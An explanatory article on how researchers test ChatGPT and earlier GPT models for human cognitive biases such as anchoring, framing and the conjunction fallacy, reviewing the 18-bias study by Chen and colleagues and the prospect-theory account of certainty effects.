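# Human cognitive biases in ChatGPT's decisions, and why they are weaker when the answer can be calculated

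## What is a cognitive bias, and how is a chatbot tested for one?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm in the way someone judges or decides. "Systematic" means that the errors lean one way, as when a shopper always remembers prices as lower than they were, rather than varying at random. Psychologists have described well over a hundred such biases in people, many of them in the tradition that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began around 1970. In recent years researchers have given the same tests to large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and especially to the models behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. These models reproduce many of the human biases, but less often when a question is plainly a calculation than when it asks for a preference or a judgement. Researchers still disagree about why.

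### Three norms

Whether an answer counts as biased depends on the norm it is compared with. For some questions, the norm is a correct answer. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

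Other questions have no correct answer, but two equivalent versions of the same question should still get the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts the standard example, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 72% of respondents chose the certain option. When the same options were described by the number of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Neither choice is a mistake on its own, but the reversal is inconsistent because only the wording had changed.

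The last norm is the typical human response, which measures likeness to people and can conflict with the other two. In a well-known task by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn are A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people turn A and 4, so a model that turns A and 7 is correct but unlike most people. A model can also be wrong in ways that people are not, so a wrong answer alone is not evidence of a human bias. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* scores correctness and human-likeness separately, and most of the wrong answers it reports were not the known human error. Even GPT-3.5, which made that error most often, did so in only 21.7% of cases.

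Some psychologists reject the first two norms as general standards. Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known critic, holds that a rule of thumb should be judged by how well it works in the settings where people use it, even if it violates logic or probability theory. On that view, some textbook biases are not faults.

### From a human experiment to a test for a model

Many of the human experiments use a vignette, a short written scenario ending in a question. Vignettes are easy to reuse with a model because it takes in text and returns text. The researcher writes two versions that differ only in the feature that should produce the bias. The version with that feature is the treatment prompt, and the neutral version is the control prompt.

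Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests for it by casting the model as a manager, for instance a marketing manager at a telecommunications company with a budget to allocate to a new service. The control prompt asks what share to allocate and offers eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, then asks the same question. The 87 comes from a number generator, so it carries no information about the right budget. Each prompt goes to the model in a separate request, so one answer cannot influence the other. Models also tend to favour options by their position in a list, so Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

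A bias score then turns the two answers into one number. In its most common form in that study, the score is

k × (control answer − treatment answer) ÷ (the larger of the two answers),

where k is 1 or −1 and fixes the sign, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction the bias predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model allocates 40% under the control prompt and 70% under the treatment prompt. The anchor was high, so the bias predicts an upward shift and k is −1. The score is −1 × (40 − 70) ÷ 70, or about 0.43. Identical answers would score 0, and no score can fall outside the range from −1 to 1.

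Because the score divides by the larger answer, a 30-point shift from 10% to 40% scores 0.75, while the same shift from 60% to 90% scores 0.33. The score is therefore better for finding the direction of a bias across many tests than for measuring any single shift. A single pair of answers is weak evidence in any case, because a model whose answers vary at random will sometimes move towards the anchor. Malberg and colleagues ran 1,000 tests for each bias. As a check, they also scored a program that picks options at random, and its average was about zero.

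When the answer is a choice between options, researchers usually compare proportions instead, such as how often the model picks the safe option under each prompt. This requires sending each prompt many times. Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2023) sent each prompt in 30 separate calls for *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, a study of 18 biases in ChatGPT.

A setting called temperature affects how much the 30 answers differ. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so repeated calls give nearly identical text. At temperature 1, the setting Chen and colleagues used, it picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so a model that gives one option a 70% chance should pick it in roughly 21 of 30 calls. Temperature 0 makes a result easy to repeat but hides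 how strongly the model favors an option. Lin (2025) also warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that the most repeatable setting may be the least typical of ordinary use.

Thirty calls to a chatbot all sample one network with one training history, so they give a good estimate of how that model answers but no information about other models. If the model picks the safe option in 27 of 30 calls, the researcher has learned that this version picks it about 90% of the time when given that exact wording. Human participants differ in upbringing, knowledge and temperament, so a pattern that holds across thirty of them probably holds for others like them. Calculating a confidence interval as if the 30 calls were 30 participants will therefore make a claim about "language models" look far more certain than it is.

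The wording of a prompt can strongly affect the result. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Repeating a single prompt would not have revealed this. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends measuring sample size by the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts. Model answers also tend to vary less than people's, so a very small shift can be statistically significant but of no practical interest.

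### Calculative and judgement tasks

A calculative task can be solved with a known formula or procedure. One of Chen and colleagues' vignettes concerns a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The task is to find the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the test catches every real case, then among 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Someone who answers 95% has ignored how rare the disease is.

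A judgement task is a request for a preference, an estimate or advice that is not worded as a calculation. One example is a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble has the higher expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability (0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200). Taking the $3,000 is still not an error, because nobody is obliged to maximise expected value on a single bet.

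Researchers tend to judge answers on the two kinds of task by different norms. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction*, sets out the usual argument that preferences, unlike beliefs, cannot be true or false of the world, so they can only be consistent or inconsistent with one another. Polonioli adds that other standards, such as evolutionary fitness, could also apply to preferences. But if the usual argument is right, comparing biases on the two kinds of task is partly comparing two definitions of "bias".

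The boundary is open to dispute, because anyone can turn the $3,000 question into a calculation by working out the expected values. Lin points out that a model may do this when the researcher meant to measure its attitude to risk. Giving the model firmer instructions does not solve the problem, because the test may then measure only how well it follows them.

Tversky and Kahneman's "Linda problem" is hard to classify for the opposite reason. It describes an outspoken woman with a history of activism and asks which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet it reads like a question about character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people's error rate fell from 77% to 27% when an experimenter asked which description was more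 frequent instead of more probable. The new wording may have made people notice that the problem called for a calculation.

Even the two versions of the 18-bias study divide problems differently. The preprint by Chen and colleagues contrasts explicitly mathematical problems with "complicated, ambiguous, and implicit" ones. The published version, *A Manager and an AI Walk Into a Bar*, contrasts problems with well-defined mathematical solutions with problems of preference. The Linda problem is implicit but has a mathematical solution, so it belongs to the second group in the preprint and the first group in the published version.

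### How a chatbot is made

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, was pretrained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books, according to *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022). This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's responses, a second model is trained to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the first model towards responses that the second one scores highly (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*). For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers also wrote conversations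 in which they played both the user and the assistant. A chatbot's bias could therefore come from the human writing used in pretraining or from the human ratings used in RLHF.

### The first studies

Binz and Schulz were among the first to run a battery of psychological experiments on a language model. They gave the largest version of GPT-3 twelve classic vignettes at temperature 0. It answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six, which included the Linda problem and the bat-and-ball question.

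Binz and Schulz doubted that these answers showed a close match to human thinking, because the vignettes are famous and GPT-3's training data probably included them or similar ones. Small changes to the vignettes also produced answers that no person would give. In one vignette, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. Asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. When the cards in Wason's task appeared in a different order, it chose to turn over A and K. Told that "the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", it still answered that the ball cost 10 cents.

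The researchers therefore also gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles, far too many for all of them to be well known. It did better than chance and somewhat worse than people. In a separate analysis of its choice probabilities, it showed three of six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people: its preferences changed between gains and losses, it favoured sure outcomes over slightly better gambles, and it gave too much weight to differences between small probabilities. This is better evidence of a human-like tendency than the vignettes are, though three of the six biases were missing.

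To avoid familiar questions, Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 150 new problems modeled on the bat and ball, each with a tempting wrong answer, and gave them to ten OpenAI models and 455 people. The smallest models mostly produced nonsense. Larger models began to give the tempting answer, and the last GPT-3 model gave it more often than people did, but ChatGPT did not follow this pattern.

| Respondent | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
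|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The remaining 26% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers were wrong in some other way, so it had lost much of the bias but still found some of the problems difficult. GPT-3 could do the arithmetic. An earlier version of the study, Hagendorff and Fabi's *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), includes a test that removes the phrase "more than" from bat-and-ball problems, which turns them into plain subtraction. GPT-3 got every one right.

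Part of the change came from how ChatGPT answered. GPT-3 replied with a phrase or a sentence, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out some working in 97% of its answers. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra also raised its correct answers from 5% to 28%. But written working doesn't explain all of the change. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no reasoning, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95% to 88%. They suggest that ChatGPT had seen enough similar problems in training to answer them directly. GPT-3 went from 2% to 92% correct on one type of problem after seeing two worked examples.

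That explanation fits less well with their other test, 50 questions that each contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when it was Noah who took them. These questions need no arithmetic and have little in common with one another, yet correct answers rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 74% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 88% for ChatGPT-4. Hagendorff and colleagues wonder whether correcting the question is always the better response, since people in conversation often let a small slip pass. Both tests asked for a fact or a sum rather than a preference, so they didn't show how ChatGPT would choose between a sure gain and a gamble.

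## Which of 18 human biases did ChatGPT reproduce?

Yang Chen, Sam Kirshner, Anton Ovchinnikov, Meena Andiappan and Tracy Jenkin tested ChatGPT for 18 human biases. Their study includes calculations, like the bat-and-ball problems, but also choices between gains, losses and risks. They posted a preprint in March 2023, and the journal *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* published the final version in 2025. They chose biases that matter to managers who order stock, schedule staff or pick suppliers. In almost half of the experiments, the models' answers matched the typical human bias.

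The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI has since replaced both, so the results describe how ChatGPT behaved that year. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), a study of how language models decide on stock orders, still treats the results as the most relevant earlier findings.

### How the experiment worked

For each bias, the researchers took a vignette from the psychological literature, which they call the standard context, and wrote two business versions of it. The inventory context concerns stock and suppliers, and the operations context covers other business matters, such as staffing and maintenance. In the standard test for the sunk-cost fallacy, the president of an airline decides whether to finish a radar-proof plane after a rival has started selling a better one. In the inventory version, a retailer decides whether to finish a line of dresses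 after a competitor has put an almost identical dress on sale very cheaply. The operations version concerns a half-built warehouse near a planned transport route that has been cancelled.

The business versions help test whether ChatGPT is repeating memorized answers. It may have learned the expected answer to a famous vignette from its training text, but it is unlikely to have seen the versions about the dresses or the warehouse. The test is only partial because many of the new versions keep the structure, and even the numbers, of the old ones. For example, in the inventory version of the disease problem, the 600 people become 600 units of demand, and the one-third chance stays the same.

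The researchers tested each bias on two models in three contexts, which gave six sets of tests per bias. Most sets had two or three conditions, and the researchers sent each condition to the June 2023 version of the model in 30 separate calls. A bias tested with three conditions in each set therefore produced 3 × 6 × 30 = 540 answers.

The calculation and preference questions differed in format as well as content. Calculation questions were open, so the model could write out its working. Most preference questions ended with a sentence for the model to complete, such as "You ___ buy a ticket for the prize draw". This made answers easy to count and made it harder for the model to avoid choosing, but it may also have discouraged the model from calculating.

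The researchers ran an earlier round from January 31 to February 4, 2023, before OpenAI's API was readily available, with ten ChatGPT conversations for each test. ChatGPT often replied that, as an AI, it had no preferences, so they asked which option was "better" where the original study had asked what people preferred. With only ten conversations per test and many refusals, the results are rough. They are useful mainly because ChatGPT's full replies include its written reasoning.

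Chen and colleagues generally treat a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. They call somewhat weaker results borderline.

### The 18 results

The columns for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 give the June 2023 results in the standard context.

| Bias | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Effect of a business context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy (invented coin tosses) | Switch between heads and tails too often | Yes, slightly | Yes, strongly | A little stronger in both models |
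| Conjunction fallacy (Linda) | 85% | Yes | Yes | GPT-3.5 near chance in inventory |
| Availability (bus stops) | Estimates fall as stops increase | No | No, and fewer errors | Fewer errors |
| Base-rate neglect | 18% correct | No, about 87% correct | No, 100% correct | GPT-3.5 less accurate in operations |
| Probability weighting | Pay more to remove a last risk than to reduce a larger one | Yes | Yes | GPT-3.5 mixed, GPT-4 reversed |
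| Overconfidence | Confidence exceeds accuracy | Often | Often | Often overconfident here too |
| Ambiguity aversion | Prefer known odds | No, answers often illogical | Yes | GPT-4: yes in operations, reversed in inventory |
| Risk aversion | Prefer the safer option | No, leaned towards risk | Yes | GPT-4: weaker in operations |
| Prospect theory | 80% take a sure gain, 8% a sure loss | No, took the sure loss | No, took both | Both gambled for gains in operations |
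| Framing (600 lives) | 72% take the sure option as lives saved, 22% as deaths | No | No | Weak sign in GPT-3.5 in operations |
| Anticipated regret | Imagined regret changes the choice | No | Yes, far more than in people | GPT-4: yes in operations, no in inventory |
| Mental accounting | Prefer one small gain to a larger gain with a loss | No | No | GPT-4: yes in inventory, reversed in operations |
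| Reference dependence | Percentages change the preference | Yes | Reversed | GPT-3.5: only in operations. GPT-4: yes in inventory, no change in operations |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Much more impatient over short delays | No, many formula errors | No | GPT-4's constant rate clearer |
| Endowment effect | 50% buy a ticket, 76% keep one | No | Yes, close to 0% and 100% | GPT-3.5: only in operations. GPT-4: yes in both |
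| Sunk-cost fallacy | Favour a project already under way | No | No | Weak sign in GPT-3.5 in operations |
| Intuitive errors (cognitive reflection test) | 1.24 of 3 correct | 2.7 of 3 correct | 3 of 3 correct | More errors, especially in GPT-3.5 |
| Confirmation bias (four cards) | 12 of 18 people | Yes | Yes, more often | GPT-3.5 made more errors of other kinds in inventory |

### Questions with a correct answer

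The models did very well on the question about a rare disease and an imperfect test, where the correct answer is about 2%. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues reported that only 11 of 60 people at Harvard Medical School answered correctly. Nearly half said 95%, and the average answer was 56%. GPT-4 was right in every call in all three contexts. In the standard context, GPT-3.5's odds of a correct answer were about 27 times those of the Harvard group, which implies roughly 26 correct answers in 30. In the early round, ChatGPT was right in seven of ten conversations, and two of its three failures were calculation errors.

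GPT-4's perfect score on the inventory version is odd. In that version, 1 in 1,000 phones is defective, and 5% of returned phones are not damaged. Read literally, this means that 95% of returned phones are damaged. The researchers still scored 2% as the correct answer, and GPT-4 gave it every time. The model probably matched the problem to the disease problem and applied the usual formula, although the 5% now meant something different. A high score on a calculative task can therefore come from matching a problem to a formula without accounting for its exact wording.

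The bus-stop question asks how many different patterns of stops a bus can make if it stops at exactly r of the ten stations on its route. The answer is 45 for two stops, 252 for five and 45 again for eight, because choosing eight stations to stop at is the same as choosing two to skip. Tversky and Kahneman found that people's estimates fell as r rose. They attributed this to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trips with two stops are easier to picture than trips with eight.

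The median answer from both GPT models was correct in every condition. GPT-3.5 made the most mistakes with five stops and did about equally well with two and eight, so its errors depended on how hard the arithmetic was. GPT-4's odds of a mistake were about an eighth of GPT-3.5's. In the one early conversation that went wrong, ChatGPT multiplied 10 by 9 for two stops and got 90, which counts every pair of stations twice. Tversky and Kahneman's participants estimated their answers, but the models calculated theirs, and a person who knew the formula would not show the bias either. These results are therefore weak evidence about availability.

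The cognitive reflection test consists of the bat-and-ball problem and two other questions with tempting wrong answers. One is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, not 100. The other is when a patch of lily pads covers half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake on day 48. The answer is day 47, not day 24. More than 3,000 people averaged 1.24 correct answers out of 3 in a study by the psychologist Shane Frederick. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.7, and GPT-4 made no mistakes. ChatGPT had averaged 2.0 a few months earlier, mainly because it answered the lily pad question correctly in only two conversations out of ten. Its most common answer was 24 days.

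All three questions are famous, so the business versions are the better test. One asks when a growing inventory reached a quarter of its capacity instead of half, so a memorised answer would be wrong. GPT-4 was still mostly correct. GPT-3.5's success rate on the doubling question was no longer clearly above 50% in either business context. Most of its errors were not the tempting answer that people tend to give, so its poor performance did not reflect the human bias.

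Both models did worse on coin tosses, and GPT-4 was less accurate than GPT-3.5. The researchers asked for a random series of 50 tosses of a fair coin. In a random series, each toss matches the one before it about half the time. People who invent a series switch between heads and tails too often, because a long run of heads doesn't look random to them. This is related to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after several heads. The correlation between each toss and the next should be close to zero, but it was −0.11 for GPT-3.5 and −0.34 for GPT-4.

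If heads and tails are equally common, the chance of a switch is (1 − correlation) ÷ 2, so GPT-3.5 switched about 55% of the time and GPT-4 about 67%. In the inventory version, GPT-4's correlation was −0.42, so it switched about 71% of the time. Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be* reported this switching as the hot-hand fallacy, but that is the opposite error, in which people expect a streak to continue. Its subheading also lists base-rate neglect and the sunk-cost fallacy as common in AI systems, although ChatGPT largely avoided both.

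GPT-4 did not improve on the Linda problem either. The models ranked eight statements about Linda from most to least likely, including that she is active in the feminist movement, that she is a bank teller, and that she is both. The combined statement should rank below each of its parts, but 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants placed it above "bank teller". ChatGPT did the same in all ten early conversations. In June, both models made the error at high rates in almost every context, with no significant difference between them in the standard one. In the inventory version, which replaced Linda with a clothing factory known for sustainable practices, the researchers calculated that GPT-3.5 did no worse than a random ranking would.

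Chen and colleagues put the chance that a random ranking contains the fallacy at one in three, which looks too low. A ranking avoids the fallacy only if "both" comes last, and a random ranking puts it last a third of the time, so two in three random rankings should contain the fallacy. Unless the researchers counted a narrower pattern than the one they describe, some of their significant results are weaker than they seem. The early round is safer evidence because all ten rankings had the typical human order of feminist, then both, then bank teller, and a random ranking would have that order only one time in six.

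ChatGPT's clearest human-like failure was on Wason's card task. None of the 18 people in Wason's experiment chose the correct pair, the vowel and the odd number. Eight turned over the vowel and the even number, and four turned over the vowel alone. There are 15 ways to turn over at least one of the four cards, so a random selection would match one of these two errors 13% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both made them significantly more often than that in all three contexts. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 in each context, and according to the journal article, as quoted by Live Science, it "always gave biased responses".

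One business version asks which storage areas to inspect to make sure that all perishable items are temperature-controlled. GPT-4 still failed with this wording. However, the task is a narrow basis for a claim about confirmation bias in general. INFORMS's *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, states that AI favours information that supports existing assumptions, but this test did not involve existing assumptions. The models were given a rule about cards, suppliers or storage areas and failed to look for the case that would break it.

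To test for overconfidence, the researchers followed the questions that have correct answers by asking how confident the model was, from 0% to 100%. The early round gave these averages:

| Test | Correct | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linda problem | 0% | 92% |
| Four cards | 0% | 100% |
| Cognitive reflection test | 67% | 100% |
| Rare disease | 70% | 100% |
| Bus stops | 90% | 100% |
| What absinthe is | 100% | 100% |

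GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also often overconfident in June. Chen and colleagues advise caution in comparing this with the classic human study, which used general-knowledge questions. ChatGPT usually answers those correctly, so high confidence is justified. The Linda problem and the card task are well known because they mislead people who feel sure of their answers, so a test that includes them will tend to find overconfidence. But ChatGPT's stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so it was of little practical use.

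### Questions about preferences

The test of ambiguity aversion uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People first choose between winning $100 if they draw a red ball and winning $100 if they draw a black one. They then choose between $100 for "red or yellow" and $100 for "black or yellow". Someone who prefers red to black presumably thinks there are fewer than 30 black balls and therefore more than 30 yellow ones, which makes "red or yellow" the better bet. But someone who is averse to ambiguity will pick "black or yellow" because its odds are certain to be 60 in 90, even though no single guess about the urn justifies both choices.

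GPT-4 showed this pattern in the standard and operations contexts, but in the inventory version, which is about importing exotic fruit, it favoured the unknown odds. GPT-3.5 showed no significant ambiguity aversion, but it often misunderstood the question, which would prevent it from showing a consistent bias in either direction. ChatGPT had also misunderstood the question in the early round, where its usual reply valued "red or yellow" at the full $100, as if all 60 of the other balls were yellow. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 showed the bias because it could follow the question.

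GPT-4 was also much more sensitive than people to prompts about regret. In this vignette, a student hurrying to a quiz suspects the car is unlocked. Hetts and colleagues gave it to 164 undergraduates. Without a regret prompt, 46% would have gone back to check. That rose to 69% among students who first imagined finding the car burgled, and fell to 35% among those who imagined being late for the quiz after going back to a car that was locked all along. GPT-3.5 went back almost every time. GPT-4 went back in 97% of calls after the burglary prompt and in none after the quiz prompt.

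GPT-4's answers shifted just as much in the operations version, where a manager decides whether to buy augmented-reality headsets now or wait for better ones. In the inventory version, it favoured placing a rush order whichever regret the prompt described. The swings may have little to do with regret. Developers train chatbots to respond to what users suggest, and a prompt that focuses on a burglary is a strong suggestion. Chen and colleagues also raise this possibility.

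The endowment effect is people's tendency to value something more once they own it. The test uses a raffle ticket with a 2.08% chance of winning $70, so its expected value is about $1.46. In one condition, the user can buy the ticket for $2, and in the other, the user already has it and can sell it for $2. Anyone who goes by expected value should refuse to buy and agree to sell. In the original experiment by Knetsch and Sinden, where people did not know the odds, 19 of the 38 people offered a ticket bought one, and 29 of the 38 who already had one kept it.

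GPT-4 almost never advised buying the ticket and never advised selling it. GPT-3.5 recommended having the ticket about equally often whether the choice was to buy it or to sell it. GPT-4 also showed the effect in the business versions, but GPT-3.5's answers seemed erratic. In the operations context, GPT-3.5 kept what it had in 80% of calls and never bought. In the inventory context, if anything, it chose to buy more often than to keep.

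This result counts against the idea that GPT-4 does well whenever a formula is available, because a single multiplication gives the answer. ChatGPT did that multiplication in the early round, and its most common advice was correct in both conditions. But ChatGPT could respond at any length in those conversations, whereas GPT-4 had to fill in a blank. The experiment can't separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of the format.

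The same vignette about furniture is used to test for mental accounting and reference dependence. Mr A's couch is $50 cheaper than it was. Mr B's chair is $100 cheaper, but his couch has gone up by $50. Each man is $50 better off, and the question is who is happier. When the price changes are given in dollars, people tend to choose Mr A, who has a gain and no loss. This is mental accounting, in which people's feelings about a total depend on how they divide it up. When the changes are given in percentages, people tend to choose Mr B, whose chair is a third off. Their judgement then depends on the original price, which serves as the reference point.

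On the furniture question, GPT-3.5 shifted as people do, choosing Mr A 60% of the time when the wording gave dollar amounts and 3% when it gave only percentages. GPT-4 shifted in the opposite direction, from 33% to 77%. GPT-4 matched the human pattern in the inventory context, but in the operations context it preferred Mr B under every wording.

Both models avoided hyperbolic discounting, which means being much more impatient over short delays than over long ones. In the vignette, the model has to say how much money would make waiting as attractive as taking $15 now. When the economist Richard Thaler asked people this, their answers implied yearly interest of 277% for a three-month delay but only 63% for a three-year one. GPT-4 calculated its answers, although the prompt only required it to fill in a blank, and used the same yearly rate for every delay. GPT-3.5 also tried to calculate but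 often misapplied the formula and asked for less than $15 after a wait, an error that impatience would not explain.

Sunk costs had almost no effect either. People are more willing to pay for the last 10% of the radar-proof plane than to spend the same amount on starting one, although the money already spent is gone in either case. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly advised against both. The only hint of the fallacy was in the operations context, where GPT-3.5 recommended finishing the warehouse in 24% of calls and never recommended the equivalent new project. The plane vignette makes refusal easy, since the rival's plane is faster and far more economical. A less obvious case might have been a harder test, although people commit the fallacy even in this one.

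On the remaining preference tests, GPT-4 tended to choose the safe option, and neither model reversed its choice when lives saved became deaths.

### Was GPT-4 better at calculation but more biased in its preferences?

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with well-defined mathematical solutions but more biased on problems that depend on preference. They expect managers to benefit most from using GPT for work that relies on established formulas. In Live Science, Chen summarized the advice as "use GPT in areas where you'd already trust a calculator".

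The advice about calculators fits the results better than the broader claim about mathematical solutions. Logic or probability determines the right answer in six of the tests. GPT-4 improved on three of them (the rare disease, the bus stops and the cognitive reflection test), all of which supply numbers and ask for a number. It did no better on the Linda problem and did worse on the coin tosses and the four cards. The Linda problem and the card task also have exact solutions, but their wording doesn't call for a calculation. The preprint's description of the difficult problems as "implicit" fits these two better than the published contrast between mathematics and preferences. Coin tossing is different because no formula produces a random series, and the model had to make up each toss while it could see the earlier ones.

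The claim about preferences is also only partly right. GPT-4 was more biased than GPT-3.5 on ambiguity, regret, ownership and risk. It was not more biased on sunk costs or delays, and on the furniture question it moved away from the human pattern. Some of the increase may reflect GPT-4's more consistent answers. GPT-3.5 passed the ambiguity test largely because its answers made little sense, so its pass is weak evidence that it was unbiased.

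Other experiments support a weaker version of the conclusion. *AI biases work* (2024) describes six studies. GPT-3.5 was biased in four of them and GPT-4 in all six, but often to a smaller degree. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a 2026 working paper that covers several families of models, reports a split similar to the one in the 18-bias study. More advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers about beliefs.

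Chen and colleagues also report notable consistency between the standard and business contexts, which makes them optimistic that GPT can offer reliable support when the details of a decision change. Both models were broadly consistent on the disease question and sunk costs, as was GPT-4 on the endowment effect. But on ambiguity, regret and mental accounting, changing the story removed or reversed GPT-4's bias. The urn and exotic fruit problems present the same odds, yet GPT-4 avoided the unknown probabilities in one and preferred them in the other, so a manager could not have used its answer on the urn to predict its advice on the fruit.

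## Does ChatGPT prefer certain outcomes?

In 2023, GPT-4 usually took a sure gain over a gamble with a slightly higher expected value. Newer OpenAI models mostly take the option with the higher expected value and choose the sure one when the expected values are equal, although they become more cautious when the stakes are very high. Whether this caution is a bias depends on the reason for it, and studies of language models often treat three different tendencies as one.

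Risk aversion means preferring a safer option to a riskier one of equal or higher expected value. The safer option doesn't have to be certain, and a risk-averse person can be consistent. The certainty effect means giving an outcome extra weight because it is certain, so that a choice reverses when all the probabilities are scaled down by the same factor. A framing effect is a change in choice when only the description changes, for example from lives saved to deaths.

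### Why the usual human choices are inconsistent

Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% of people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When both probabilities are divided by four, most people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000, worth $800 on average, to a 25% chance of $3,000, worth $750.

Either choice is reasonable on its own. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, people can value money however they like, and someone with little use for a fourth thousand dollars may well take the sure $3,000. Write u(x) for the value of x dollars to that person, and let u(0) be 0. Taking the sure $3,000 means that

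u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000),

so the same person should also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000. No way of valuing money fits both of the usual choices, so ordinary risk aversion can't explain them. The scaled-down choice is really the original one with a three-in-four chance that the whole offer falls through. That chance is the same for both options and gives no reason to switch.

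Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect. According to *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), a 2023 count found evidence consistent with it in 78% of 143 studies. But random errors can produce a similar pattern. Suppose people prefer the $3,000 option in both pairs but sometimes choose carelessly. After the scaling, the options differ only a quarter as much in expected utility, so mistakes are more likely, and some people will switch to the $4,000 by accident. Another group of researchers asked people to value each gamble instead of choosing between them, and found little overall support for the effect. Language models' answers also vary at random, so the same problem applies to tests of the certainty effect in models.

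### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, replaces both the amounts of money and the probabilities with subjective versions. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) fit a standard form of the theory to the choices of people and language models. In this form, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^σ, and a loss of x dollars has a value of −λ × x^σ. If σ is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, a loss counts for more than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human estimates of about 0.88 for σ and 2.25 for λ.

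A weighting function then turns each probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little, but certainty keeps its full weight of 1. For example, if γ were 0.6, an 80% chance would have a weight of only 0.60, and chances of 25% and 20% would have weights of 0.29 and 0.26. Lowering a probability from 100% to 80% would therefore reduce its weight by 40%, but lowering it from 25% to 20% would reduce its weight by only about 10%.

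Multiplying these weights by the values, with σ at 0.88, gives roughly the following scores:

| Choice | $3,000 option | $4,000 option |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000 | 1,150 | 890 |
| A 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000 | 330 | 390 |

The theory predicts that people will choose the sure $3,000 in the original pair and the $4,000 gamble in the scaled-down one, as most do. For losses, the scores turn negative and the preference flips, because the gamble's −890 is better than the sure loss's −1,150. People do tend to gamble on losses, and only 8% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents chose to pay $3,000 rather than face an 80% chance of losing $4,000. Loss aversion doesn't affect this choice, because λ multiplies both options equally. It matters when a single gamble can bring either a gain or a loss.

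Prospect theory also allows for framing effects, because people count gains and losses from a reference point that can depend on how the outcome is described. Saving 200 of 600 people is a gain if the reference point is 600 deaths, but the same outcome is a loss of 400 people if the reference point is no deaths.

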